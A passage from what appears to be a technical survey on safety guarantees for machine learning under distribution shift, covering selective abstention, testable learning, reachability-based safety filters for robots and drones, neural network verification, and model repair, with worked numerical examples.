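The system answers a question only if every M in C gives the same output. If C contains the true mapping, every answer is correct, for any test distribution. No other method can answer more questions with the same certainty, because for any question the system leaves unanswered, at least two different answers fit the data.

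The system can often answer questions it has never seen. Suppose the training data contain "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa". Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third leaves the words "area of Ohio", and the same arithmetic on the queries gives the right symbols. This works even if the data don't determine which symbols come from "area" and which from "of".

To avoid checking all of C, Khani and colleagues choose two matrices. They relax the requirement that entries be whole numbers, take the first matrix from the interior of C, and draw the second at random from a small ball around the first. If any two models in C give different outputs for a question, these two will as well, with probability 1. The outputs are linear in M, so these two could match by chance only if the random direction fell exactly within a slice of lower dimension. The shortcut depends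 on this linearity. For example, two random thresholds at 3.7 and 4.2 would both classify 4.5 as positive, although a threshold of 4.8, which also fits the data, would classify it as negative.

Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, which has 880 questions about US geography, 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system recovered the correct set of symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, with no wrong answers. The best ordinary parser at the time had 91.1% precision and recall, so it answered far more questions but got some wrong. Khani and colleagues suggest using their method as a first filter and passing the questions it leaves unanswered to people.

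The assumption about words is false for this dataset, because "largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city. Using pairs of adjacent words partly handled this problem, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee the perfect precision observed. With no errors in about 165 complete queries, the true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence, and the error rate on very different questions remains unknown.

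### Using unlabelled test data

Requiring unanimity can be too strict. Suppose the correct label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it, and all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie between any two neighbouring training inputs, so the system would have to abstain on every new number.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that unlabelled test inputs help here. Given a batch of 1,000, the system can abstain on any stretch between neighbouring training inputs that contains more than 10 test inputs, and answer "negative" everywhere else. The true interval contains no training input, so it lies within a single stretch. If the system answers there, it makes at most 10 errors, or 1% of the batch. This also stops the spammer, because a million copies of one picture form a suspicious cluster even if each copy looks normal.

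Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled training data.
2. Look for another rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they differ and return to step 2, counting only the inputs that the system still answers. Otherwise, stop.

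The search resembles the training of Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, but here the system abstains where h and c disagree. The true rule agrees with h on the training data, so it is always a candidate for c. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the answered test inputs, the search would find a disagreement at least that large and continue. The algorithm never abstains on a training input and stops within 1/ε rounds, so it seldom abstains on new inputs from p0.

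The theorem assumes that the true rule belongs to a class of VC dimension v and is the same in training and use. It places no limit on p*. With n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the system gives wrong answers on at most 2ε of inputs from p* and abstains on at most ε of inputs from p0, where

ε = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

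For v = 10 and n = 100,000, these limits are about 20% and 10% at 95% confidence. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(v/n) is unavoidable, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Without a shift, the error can shrink as v/n, so halving it takes only twice as much.

The first limit is on errors as a share of all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. If the system abstains on 90% of inputs, a 5% limit allows half of its answers to be wrong.

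The theorem limits abstention on p0 because no useful limit holds for every p*. But the earlier bounds on the error rate also apply to abstention. If a system abstains on 1% of inputs from p0, it abstains on at most 51% of the street camera's pictures by the total variation bound, and at most 6% by the sixfold limit. The system may also abstain mostly on people who are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method for tasks such as classifying faces, where they would prefer that designers collect more diverse data or not use machine learning at all.

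They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trains a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and abstains on inputs that clearly come from the test set. For the adversarial test, they took one misclassified example of each of eight letters and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of each to the test data. With a suitable cut-off, the method had a low error rate on these data and seldom abstained on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without seeing test data, had an error rate of 0.8% when the test data combined ordinary letters with capitals, but 76.8% on the adversarial data.

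Rejectron's search takes the most computation because it needs a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labels, which is NP-hard even for simple classes of rules. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a procedure that handles only one kind of noise is enough. They also proved that an efficient solution to either problem gives an efficient solution to the other.

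### Rejecting the whole test set

A cheaper option is to decide once for the whole batch. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs and either rejects the test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. The contract has two parts:

- *Soundness.* If the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on p* is at most ε.
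- *Completeness.* If the inputs have the same distribution in training and use, the learner accepts.

Each part of the contract holds with high probability. Without completeness, a learner could meet the contract by rejecting everything. Soundness requires no assumption about the distribution of test inputs, but it requires that one rule in the class is correct on both the training and test data. The algorithms also need the training inputs to follow a simple distribution, such as a normal one.

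The basic algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of inputs, such as E[x₁²x₃]. It rejects the test set if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably from its value under p0. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of that degree to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on average under p0 are also close under p*. For many classes, the true rule lies between two such polynomials, so the accuracy carries over to the test data. With 100 inputs and moments up to degree 4, the algorithm compares about 4.6 million averages.

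Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several classes, including linear classifiers and decision trees. For some other classes, such as convex sets, meeting the guarantee takes far longer than ordinary learning. Here the label depends on whether the input lies inside a region without dents or holes. With d normally distributed input variables, ordinary learning takes time of roughly 2^√d, while any learner that meets this contract needs roughly 2^d. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks with numerical outputs. Its fastest algorithm is for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than those in current use.

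Completeness is also a weak promise because it applies only when the inputs haven't shifted at all. A learner may reject the street camera's pictures even if its classifier would do well on them. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) point out that the early algorithms can reject a test set over a shift much smaller than ε. Their own versions must accept when the total variation distance is at most a fixed multiple of ε. They also give the first efficient algorithms that abstain on individual inputs, for normally distributed training inputs. These algorithms look for regions where nearly all the test inputs are outliers and abstain there.

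Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting whole test sets is not much easier than choosing individual inputs to reject, if the algorithm has to work for every training distribution. When a learner rejects a test set, it has detected a difference between training and test inputs. Their construction turns this into a weak test for single inputs and combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. The system abstains in regions where nearly all the inputs come from the test set, and uses the learner's classifier in regions where the learner accepts. In the remaining regions, test inputs are so rare that any answer is acceptable.

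Therefore, there is probably no efficient algorithm of either kind even for linear classifiers without an assumption about the training inputs, because such an algorithm would also solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. For linear classifiers, this difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

### Asking for help

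An agent that acts in the world may not be able to learn from its mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* observes that most online learning algorithms essentially try every possible behaviour and see what works, which is acceptable only if every mistake can be repaired. The 2024 paper proposes giving the agent a mentor it can ask for help.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for environments with infinitely many states, where some actions can't be undone. Their agent can ask a mentor for help and can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. Its regret (the reward it loses by acting less than ideally) and the number of times it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps,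 for instance, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so the share of steps on which it asks would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

As in Li and colleagues' framework, each refusal brings new information, but here the agent also has to avoid harm while it learns. The guarantee depends on the mentor being available and giving good advice, and on the measure of similarity. If two states count as similar but call for different actions, the agent could wrongly apply what it learned in one to the other without asking. If no mentor can answer in time, the agent needs a safe fallback policy.

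### When no rule in the class is right

The methods for prediction all assume that some rule in the chosen class is right, or nearly right, in both training and use. When this is false, all the rules that fit the training data can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that in the threshold example the true label is positive only between 4 and 8, and the training data stop at 7. Every threshold that fits the data would label 9 as positive, so the system answers instead of abstaining. If all the test inputs lie above 8, it is wrong every time.

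A single wrong training label can cause similar errors. Suppose the true threshold is 4, and the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, but someone has labelled 5 as negative. The thresholds consistent with these labels lie between 5 and 6, so the system wrongly labels 4.5 as negative. Khani and colleagues handle noise by keeping every model that disagrees with at most a stated number of training labels. If the designers allow one wrong label, thresholds anywhere between 3 and 7 remain possible. The system abstains throughout that range and is correct outside it. The designers still have to know a limit on the number of wrong labels.

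A richer class is more likely to include the true rule, but it also makes the system abstain more often. If the class contains every possible labelling, then for any new input, some rules consistent with the training data give a positive label and others a negative one, so the system abstains on every new input. Designers therefore need a class large enough to include the true rule but small enough for the consistent rules to agree. GeoQuery, with 172 different words and 57 predicates, allowed such a class. Nobody has shown how to choose one for photographs or open-ended text.

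Unlabelled data isn't enough to keep the contract if the correct labels change. For the customer who counts vans as cars, completeness requires a testable learner to accept the pictures, even though its classifier may be wrong about every van. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan's version of the contract for imperfect rules guarantees only an error rate of ε plus a multiple of λ, the unknown term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. They prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

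When a learner can abstain on individual inputs, even a small error rate in the best rule in the class substantially weakens what the learner can guarantee. Suppose that rule has an error rate of at most η on both p0 and p*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee that its error rate on p* and its abstention rate on p0 are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%. Reducing the bound to 1% would require a rule that is wrong on only 0.08% of inputs.

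## Promising that a safe state can always be reached

Refusing to answer is only safe if nothing bad happens while the system waits. A car travelling at 20 m/s keeps moving while its controller outputs "don't know", so the controller also needs a safe action. One solution is to guarantee safety but not performance. Designers choose a conservative policy they understand well, such as full braking, and let the learned policy take any action from which the conservative one can still recover. Amodei and colleagues give the example of diving towards the ground, which is fine as long as the aircraft can pull out in time.

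Designers rarely know what a neural network will do with an unfamiliar picture, but they often know a vehicle's stopping distance, which doesn't depend on whether the picture resembles the training data. A guarantee based on stopping distance also holds after retraining, because it doesn't depend on the learned policy. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) therefore want a safety mechanism that works with any learning algorithm and intervenes only when necessary. Such a mechanism can protect a robot even at the start of training, when its policy is useless.

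### A braking car

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m to stop. If the road surface could reduce braking by up to 1 m/s², the designer can rely on only 4 m/s², which raises the distance to 50 m. A supervisor can let a learned driver do anything while the car has more room than it needs to stop, and brake fully as soon as it no longer does.

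If the road never reduces the car's braking by more than 1 m/s² and the car starts with enough room to stop, this contract guarantees that the car never hits the obstacle. The assumption bounds disturbances and doesn't involve a test distribution, so the road can change every day, or an adversary can choose its surface, as long as the loss of braking stays within the bound. The contract doesn't guarantee that the car makes progress, so a parked car would satisfy it.

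A weaker assumption requires more room. The car needs 100 m to allow for a loss of 3 m/s², and to allow for a loss of 5 m/s², it must never start moving.

### The game against the disturbance

Reachability analysis extends this calculation to systems without a simple formula for the stopping distance. Control theorists, including Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999) and Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), developed it long before anyone applied it to deep learning. Fisac and colleagues use a version with the following parts:

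1. *Dynamics.* The state s is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. It changes at the rate ds/dt = f(s, u, d), where u is the control and d is a disturbance that stands for everything the model leaves out. For the car, s consists of the distance z to the obstacle and the speed v. Then dz/dt = −v and dv/dt = u + d, where u is at least −5 and d is between 0 and 1.
2. *Failure set.* Designers define a margin l(s) that is negative in every state they want to avoid. For the car, l(s) = z.
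3. *Game.* The controller tries to keep the lowest margin over the whole future as high as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance to make it as low as possible. A controller that can withstand the worst disturbance can also withstand milder ones.
4. *Value function.* V(s) is the lowest margin the system ever reaches from state s if both sides play optimally. For the car, V = z − v²/8. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, V = 10, so the car can stop at least 10 m short of it.
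5. *Safe set.* This contains every state with V(s) ≥ 0. A car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s hasn't crashed yet, but it is outside the safe set because even full braking can't prevent a collision.
6. *Hand-over rule.* The learned policy acts while V(s) > 0. When V(s) reaches 0, the safe policy takes over and chooses the control that does best against the worst disturbance.

For most systems, nobody can write down V directly. A computer finds it by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its full name, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Once V has stopped changing with the length of the game, the equation is

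min{ l(s) − V(s), max over u of min over d of ∇V(s)·f(s, u, d) } = 0.

The first term ensures that V never exceeds the current margin. The second is the rate at which V changes when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. For the moving car, this rate is

−v − (v/4)(u + d).

The best control is u = −5 and the worst disturbance is d = 1, which gives −v + v = 0. The formula for V therefore solves the equation.

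The state changes continuously, so the system can't leave the safe set without crossing its boundary. At the boundary, the safe policy keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the bound. This argument doesn't depend on the learned policy, so the guarantee holds however bad that policy is.

### Learning the bound and checking it in use

A bound that is too wide leaves the system little freedom, and one that is too narrow can cause a crash. Suppose the designer assumed that braking would weaken by at most 1 m/s², but a wet road weakens it by 2 m/s². The supervisor starts braking 50 m from the obstacle, but the car needs 67 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

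Fisac and colleagues learn the bound from data. They subtract the acceleration the model predicts from the acceleration they measure, which gives the disturbance at each state the system visits. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar states have similar disturbances, then estimates the disturbance and its uncertainty at every other state. Their bound is the 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the estimated loss of braking is 0.4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², the upper limit is about 0.8 m/s² and the car needs 48 m to stop.

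The 95% applies to each state separately, so the bound is less likely to hold everywhere at once. Fisac and colleagues prove that, for safety, it is enough for the bound to hold at all states with one value of V between zero and the current value. For example, a car with 10 m to spare is safe if the bound holds wherever the car would have exactly 5 m to spare, because full braking there keeps the spare distance from shrinking further. But the designer doesn't know in advance at which value the bound holds.

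The system therefore keeps checking the bound during use. With each new measurement, it updates the probability that the disturbance at the current state is within its bound. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the safe policy takes over even if V is still positive. This check guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at the current state. A stricter check would cover all the states with the same V, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time.

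They tested the method on small quadrotor drones that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m. In one flight, the learning algorithm began with all its weights at zero, so the drone went into free fall. The safe policy applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learned policy could climb, and after about 60 seconds it roughly followed the intended path. The drone never crashed, but the interventions slowed learning because the algorithm learned little from data collected while the safe policy was in control.

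In another flight, the drone computed a new bound from only 10 seconds of data, and the resulting safe set was too large. The check detected disturbances close to the edge of the bound and repeatedly kept the drone away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, a better bound made these interventions unnecessary.

In the last test, the designers allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², which was ample in normal flight, and then turned on a fan near the floor. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the local check, but with the check it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow. This is strong evidence that the check helps in practice when conditions change, although it isn't guaranteed to catch every change in time. For example, if the first sign of ice comes when the car is already at the edge of its safe set, full braking may be too late.

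### The cost of more dimensions

The standard way to compute V is on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each number in the state, the drone's height and vertical speed require 10,000 points. A full description of a drone's motion has 12 numbers (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates) and would require 10²⁴ points. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to using the method directly. Fisac and colleagues avoided this growth by considering only vertical flight. Each new safe set then took about two seconds to compute.

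Designers can sometimes split a system into parts that barely affect one another and analyse each part separately. Faster hardware also helps, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver that runs on a graphics processor. But a processor that is 100 times faster allows only one more dimension at the same resolution.

Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. DeepReach, a 2021 method by Bansal and Tomlin, uses deep learning for high-dimensional reachability problems, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys methods that learn V by trial and error. The proof requires the true V, so it doesn't automatically apply to an approximation. If the network overestimates V by 5 m, the supervisor in the car lets the learned driver continue until the car is 5 m past the last point where it could stop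 in time.

If designers knew that the network was never wrong by more than 5 m, they could hand over when the estimate fell to 5 m. They would also need a safe policy they could trust, since a policy derived from the approximate V may choose the wrong action. Testing the network on many states doesn't establish a limit on its error, because the error could be larger at an untested state. Proving a limit on the network's output could help, but the designers would have to compare that output with a true value they can't compute.

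### Safe sets inside a learned model

Some failures have no usable equations. For example, nobody can easily write down the dynamics of an open bag of sweets, or the exact set of states in which it spills. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it.

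The world model learns from recorded robot movements, including failures. People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to recognise failures from the latent state. Reinforcement learning then finds the value function and a safe policy by trying actions inside the world model, so the robot can learn to avoid spilling sweets without spilling more of them. In use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and overrides the action if the predicted value is too low.

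The exact equation for discrete steps is V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}, where s′ is the state that follows action a. To make learning converge, Nakamura and colleagues use

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)},

where γ is slightly below 1. This change can hide distant failures. Suppose the margin is 1 before a failure and −1 from then on. If the failure is unavoidable and n steps away, the formula gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. For γ = 0.99, V is positive from 69 steps away, so the filter would treat a doomed robot as safe. At 15 decisions per second, that is 4.6 seconds before the failure. A value of γ closer to 1 reduces the problem, and so does handing over at a value above zero, as Nakamura and colleagues do.

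The new equation also has no opponent. When the world model makes random predictions, the method averages over them instead of taking the worst case. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) is an attempt to bring disturbances back into the learned model.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car for which they could compute the true safe set. Starting from 250 states in that set, the safe policy using images avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for a similar learned policy that had access to the true state. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36% to 20%. There were only 50 runs of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

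They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately used a poor policy, which had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet each. The filter didn't hinder a better policy. It also worked with bags of other colours and on a different tablecloth, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These were stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model couldn't predict how the bags would move.

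These reductions in failures are useful, but the method doesn't guarantee them. Nakamura and colleagues say that it lacks formal assurances because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can all be wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, similarly describes such filters as "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees".

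### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

Incomplete training data can make a filter too cautious or too confident. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a crash. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of the more dangerous error, overconfidence. The world model in that paper was trained on data in which no car entered a certain forbidden region. It predicted that a car entering the region would jump to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger.

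In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had combined reachability analysis with the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Fisac and colleagues' check was a step in this direction, but it detects unexpected forces, not unfamiliar images. Seo and colleagues combine the two directly. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the method counts the predicted state as a failure, like the failures that people have labelled. Reachability analysis then finds the actions that avoid both kinds of failure. With detection alone, the robot would recognize an unfamiliar situation only once it was in one, when it might be too late to get out.

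They compared filters in 1,000 simulated runs of a task in which a robot arm removes the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The figures are percentages:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Labelled failures and unfamiliar states | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
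| The same, but random noise also counts as unfamiliar | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

Adding unfamiliar states reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but made the filter override five times as many actions. The most cautious version had slightly fewer failures still, but it finished so few runs that it succeeded less often than the robot with no filter.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on recorded trajectories held out of training. This guarantees that the filter rarely treats familiar situations as unfamiliar. It does not limit how often the filter accepts unfamiliar situations, because the designers have no representative examples of them. The networks may also agree on a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues therefore claim a statistical guarantee only for this component, not for the whole filter. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts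 the filter's caution according to the prediction errors observed in use, an approach closer to Fisac and colleagues' check.

### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

A filter can also reject safe actions because the latent state leaves out something important. Suppose a robot is about to push a ball past a block, and the world model gives the same latent state whether or not the block is in the way. The filter then has to give the same output in both cases, so to prevent the collision, it must also reject the push when the path is clear.

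In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect from recorded actions with known outcomes. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe actions that are in the same cell as an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all these safe actions to refuse every recorded unsafe one. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, that means refusing at least 30% of safe actions. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but no classifier can separate two cases with exactly the same latent state and action.

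They then use conformal prediction to set such a classifier's threshold, calibrating it on unsafe actions that weren't in the classifier's training data. With a chosen level of 5%, the filter accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most 5%. If the backup policy also works as assumed, each step from a recoverable state leads to an unrecoverable one with a probability of at most 5%.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for the braking car. The 5% applies to a single proposed action. If a planner proposes 20 unsafe actions, and the filter's errors are independent and occur at exactly this rate, the filter has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. The proof also assumes that unsafe actions in use come from the same distribution as those in the calibration data, so the contract again depends on a test distribution. Classical reachability analysis had avoided that dependence.

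Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a visual navigation task: a classifier trained on an existing world model's latent state, a world model trained with the safety labels, and a separate network trained to extract safety information from the images. At the same guaranteed error rate, the separate network had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This network can recover information that the world model discards, provided the images contain it.

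### The model and the list of failures

All these guarantees depend on the model of the dynamics and the list of failures. Fisac and colleagues call the dependence on the model a fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. Their drone experiments show that the model can still be quite simple, since they treated the drone as a single point with mass and let the disturbance bound cover the rest. This works when engineers know the main forces, can measure the error, and know the state accurately. In the experiments, a motion-capture system in the room provided the state.

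The objection is much stronger for learned world models. A world model's predictions are reliable only if the situation resembles its training data, so a filter based on one still relies on much of the implicit contract that reachability analysis was meant to replace. The M&M's bags are an example. The classical guarantee is worth having for vehicles and drones with well-understood dynamics, but a latent filter for tasks such as handling soft objects is better regarded as a way to reduce failures.

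An incomplete list of failures is a problem even with a perfect model. The braking supervisor protects the car from the obstacle ahead, but it would brake sharply in front of a lorry that is following too closely. If the designer adds a collision with the lorry to the list, there may be no safe action left once the lorry is close enough. The supervisor would have had to avoid that situation earlier, which requires a model that includes the lorry. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that systems that run a power grid can fail in too many ways for designers to list.

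Latent filters make it easier to add failures, because people can label pictures of them instead of defining them mathematically. With Nakamura and colleagues' method, each added failure requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this step by training one filter for many possible failures, so that while the robot is in use, a user can specify which one to avoid by providing an image. Someone still has to think of the failure, and it has to be visible. If a robot cracks a pipe inside a wall, a camera in the room can't capture the damage.

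## Promising stated properties of the trained model

A latent safety filter relies on a learned model of the world, and its designers have no complete description of the world to compare it with. But they can read every weight of the network, which is a mathematical function, so they can prove facts about its outputs. These proofs cover only what the network computes, which may still be wrong about the world.

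### Every input in a region

In this kind of contract, the assumption is that the input lies in a stated region, and the guarantee is that the output has a stated property for every input in that region. Because neither part refers to p0 or p*, the guarantee holds for any test distribution on the region, and for inputs an adversary chooses from it. The assumption concerns one input at a time, so a program can check it before each call, as with Meyer's preconditions.

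Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, is a good candidate for such a contract. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) expect it to lower the sending rate when the connection is losing many packets. Designers can state this as a property that the change in the sending rate must be negative for every input with heavy packet loss. A low average error on held-out data wouldn't show that the property holds, because heavy packet loss may be rare in p0.

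A network that always slows down would also have this property, and it would be useless. Designers therefore also need evidence that their network performs well, and that evidence still depends on the test distribution.

For images, the usual property is local robustness. The region contains every picture that differs from one known picture by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the network must give the same label to all of them. This rules out some adversarial attacks, but it doesn't help much with distribution shift. A night picture differs from a day picture in nearly every pixel, so small regions around the recogniser's daytime training pictures contain no night pictures.

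### Bounding the output

A neural network verifier searches for an input in the region that breaks the property. It returns one if it finds it, and otherwise tries to prove that none exists. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 is enough to show how the proof works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Here ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the designers want to prove that y is at most 2.5.

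The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. Adding these intervals gives a range of 0 to 3 for y, which does not prove the property.

The property is nevertheless true. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₁. Otherwise y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y is at most 2, so its true range is 0 to 2. The interval method overestimates this range because it bounds each hidden unit separately, even though both depend on the same inputs. The two units can't reach their maximums together, since h₁ reaches 1 only if x₂ = 0 and h₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1.

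Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, and h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂ because that sum is never negative. So

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₁ + x₂ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

This is just enough to prove the property. It would not prove that y is at most 2.2, which is also true.

A complete verifier, which always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time, closes the remaining gap by branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In this network, only h₁ can be either on or off. With h₁ on, y = 2x₁, and with h₁ off, y = x₁ + x₂, so both cases give the exact limit of 2. The verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the square at x₁ = 0.5 and then the right half at x₂ = 0.5, even the simple interval method gives limits of 2, 2.5 and 2.5 for the three pieces, which proves the original property.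 If the designers had claimed that y is at most 1.5, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y = 2.

If n hidden units could each be on or off, a verifier may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases, or about a billion for 30 units. Verifiers are practical only because good bounds let them settle most cases without splitting them further.

### The scale of current verifiers

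Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). By July 2026 it had grown to 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets containing 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

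The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 problems for this network had a total time limit of six hours, or 20 minutes each on average. Many of the other networks were far smaller. Those for aircraft collision avoidance have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The image classifiers based on transformers, the architecture behind language models, have at most 76,000 parameters. These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and a tool that ran out of time on a problem scored nothing for it.

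A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. Reliability matters even more now that developers are starting to use AI to write verifiers. An AI coding assistant wrote the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months under the direction of developers at Stony Brook University.

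Many verifiers prove properties using exact real numbers, but a network in use rounds its calculations, so an output proved to be just within the limit can fall just outside it on the actual computer. For 2026, the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that broke the property only within a numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results can still depend on the software that runs the network. Designers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

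### Repairing a probabilistic model

When a verifier finds a counterexample, designers can retrain the network and check it again, but the new network may fail too. Model repair instead changes the existing model as little as possible so that the property holds. The version that Amodei and colleagues cited, by Ghosh and colleagues (2016), applies to probabilistic models such as Markov chains, in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities.

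Suppose a learned chain has a 2% chance of failure at each step. The probability of a failure within ten steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The designers want at most 10%, so they look for the new failure probability q that solves

minimise |q − 0.02|, subject to 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ ≤ 0.10.

The answer is q = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. Larger chains have many probabilities to adjust, but the problem has the same form.

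Whether this makes anything safer depends on what the 2% represents. Suppose a car chooses a risky manoeuvre in 10% of steps and the manoeuvre fails 20% of the time, for a failure rate of 2% per step. The designers control how often the car chooses the manoeuvre. If they reduce that to 5.24% of steps, the failure rate per step actually falls to 1.05%.

The designers don't control the second number, which describes the road and other drivers. If they change it from 20% to 10.5% in the model, the model also meets the 10% limit, but it is now wrong, and the car still fails within ten steps 18% of the time. A repair contract therefore needs to list the numbers that the designers may change, and each should correspond to something they can set.

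Ghosh and colleagues also considered repairing the data a model learns from, and the same distinction applies. Suppose the 2% came from 20 failures in 1,000 recorded steps. Removing 10 of those failures would lower the estimate to about 1%. The repaired model would be more accurate than the original if those 10 were faulty sensor readings, but it would understate the failure rate if they were real failures.

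How well even a genuine repair works depends on the conditions of use. If the manoeuvre fails 40% of the time on icy roads, the repaired car has a 19% chance of failing within ten steps on those roads, slightly higher than the original car's chance on dry roads.

### Repairing a neural network

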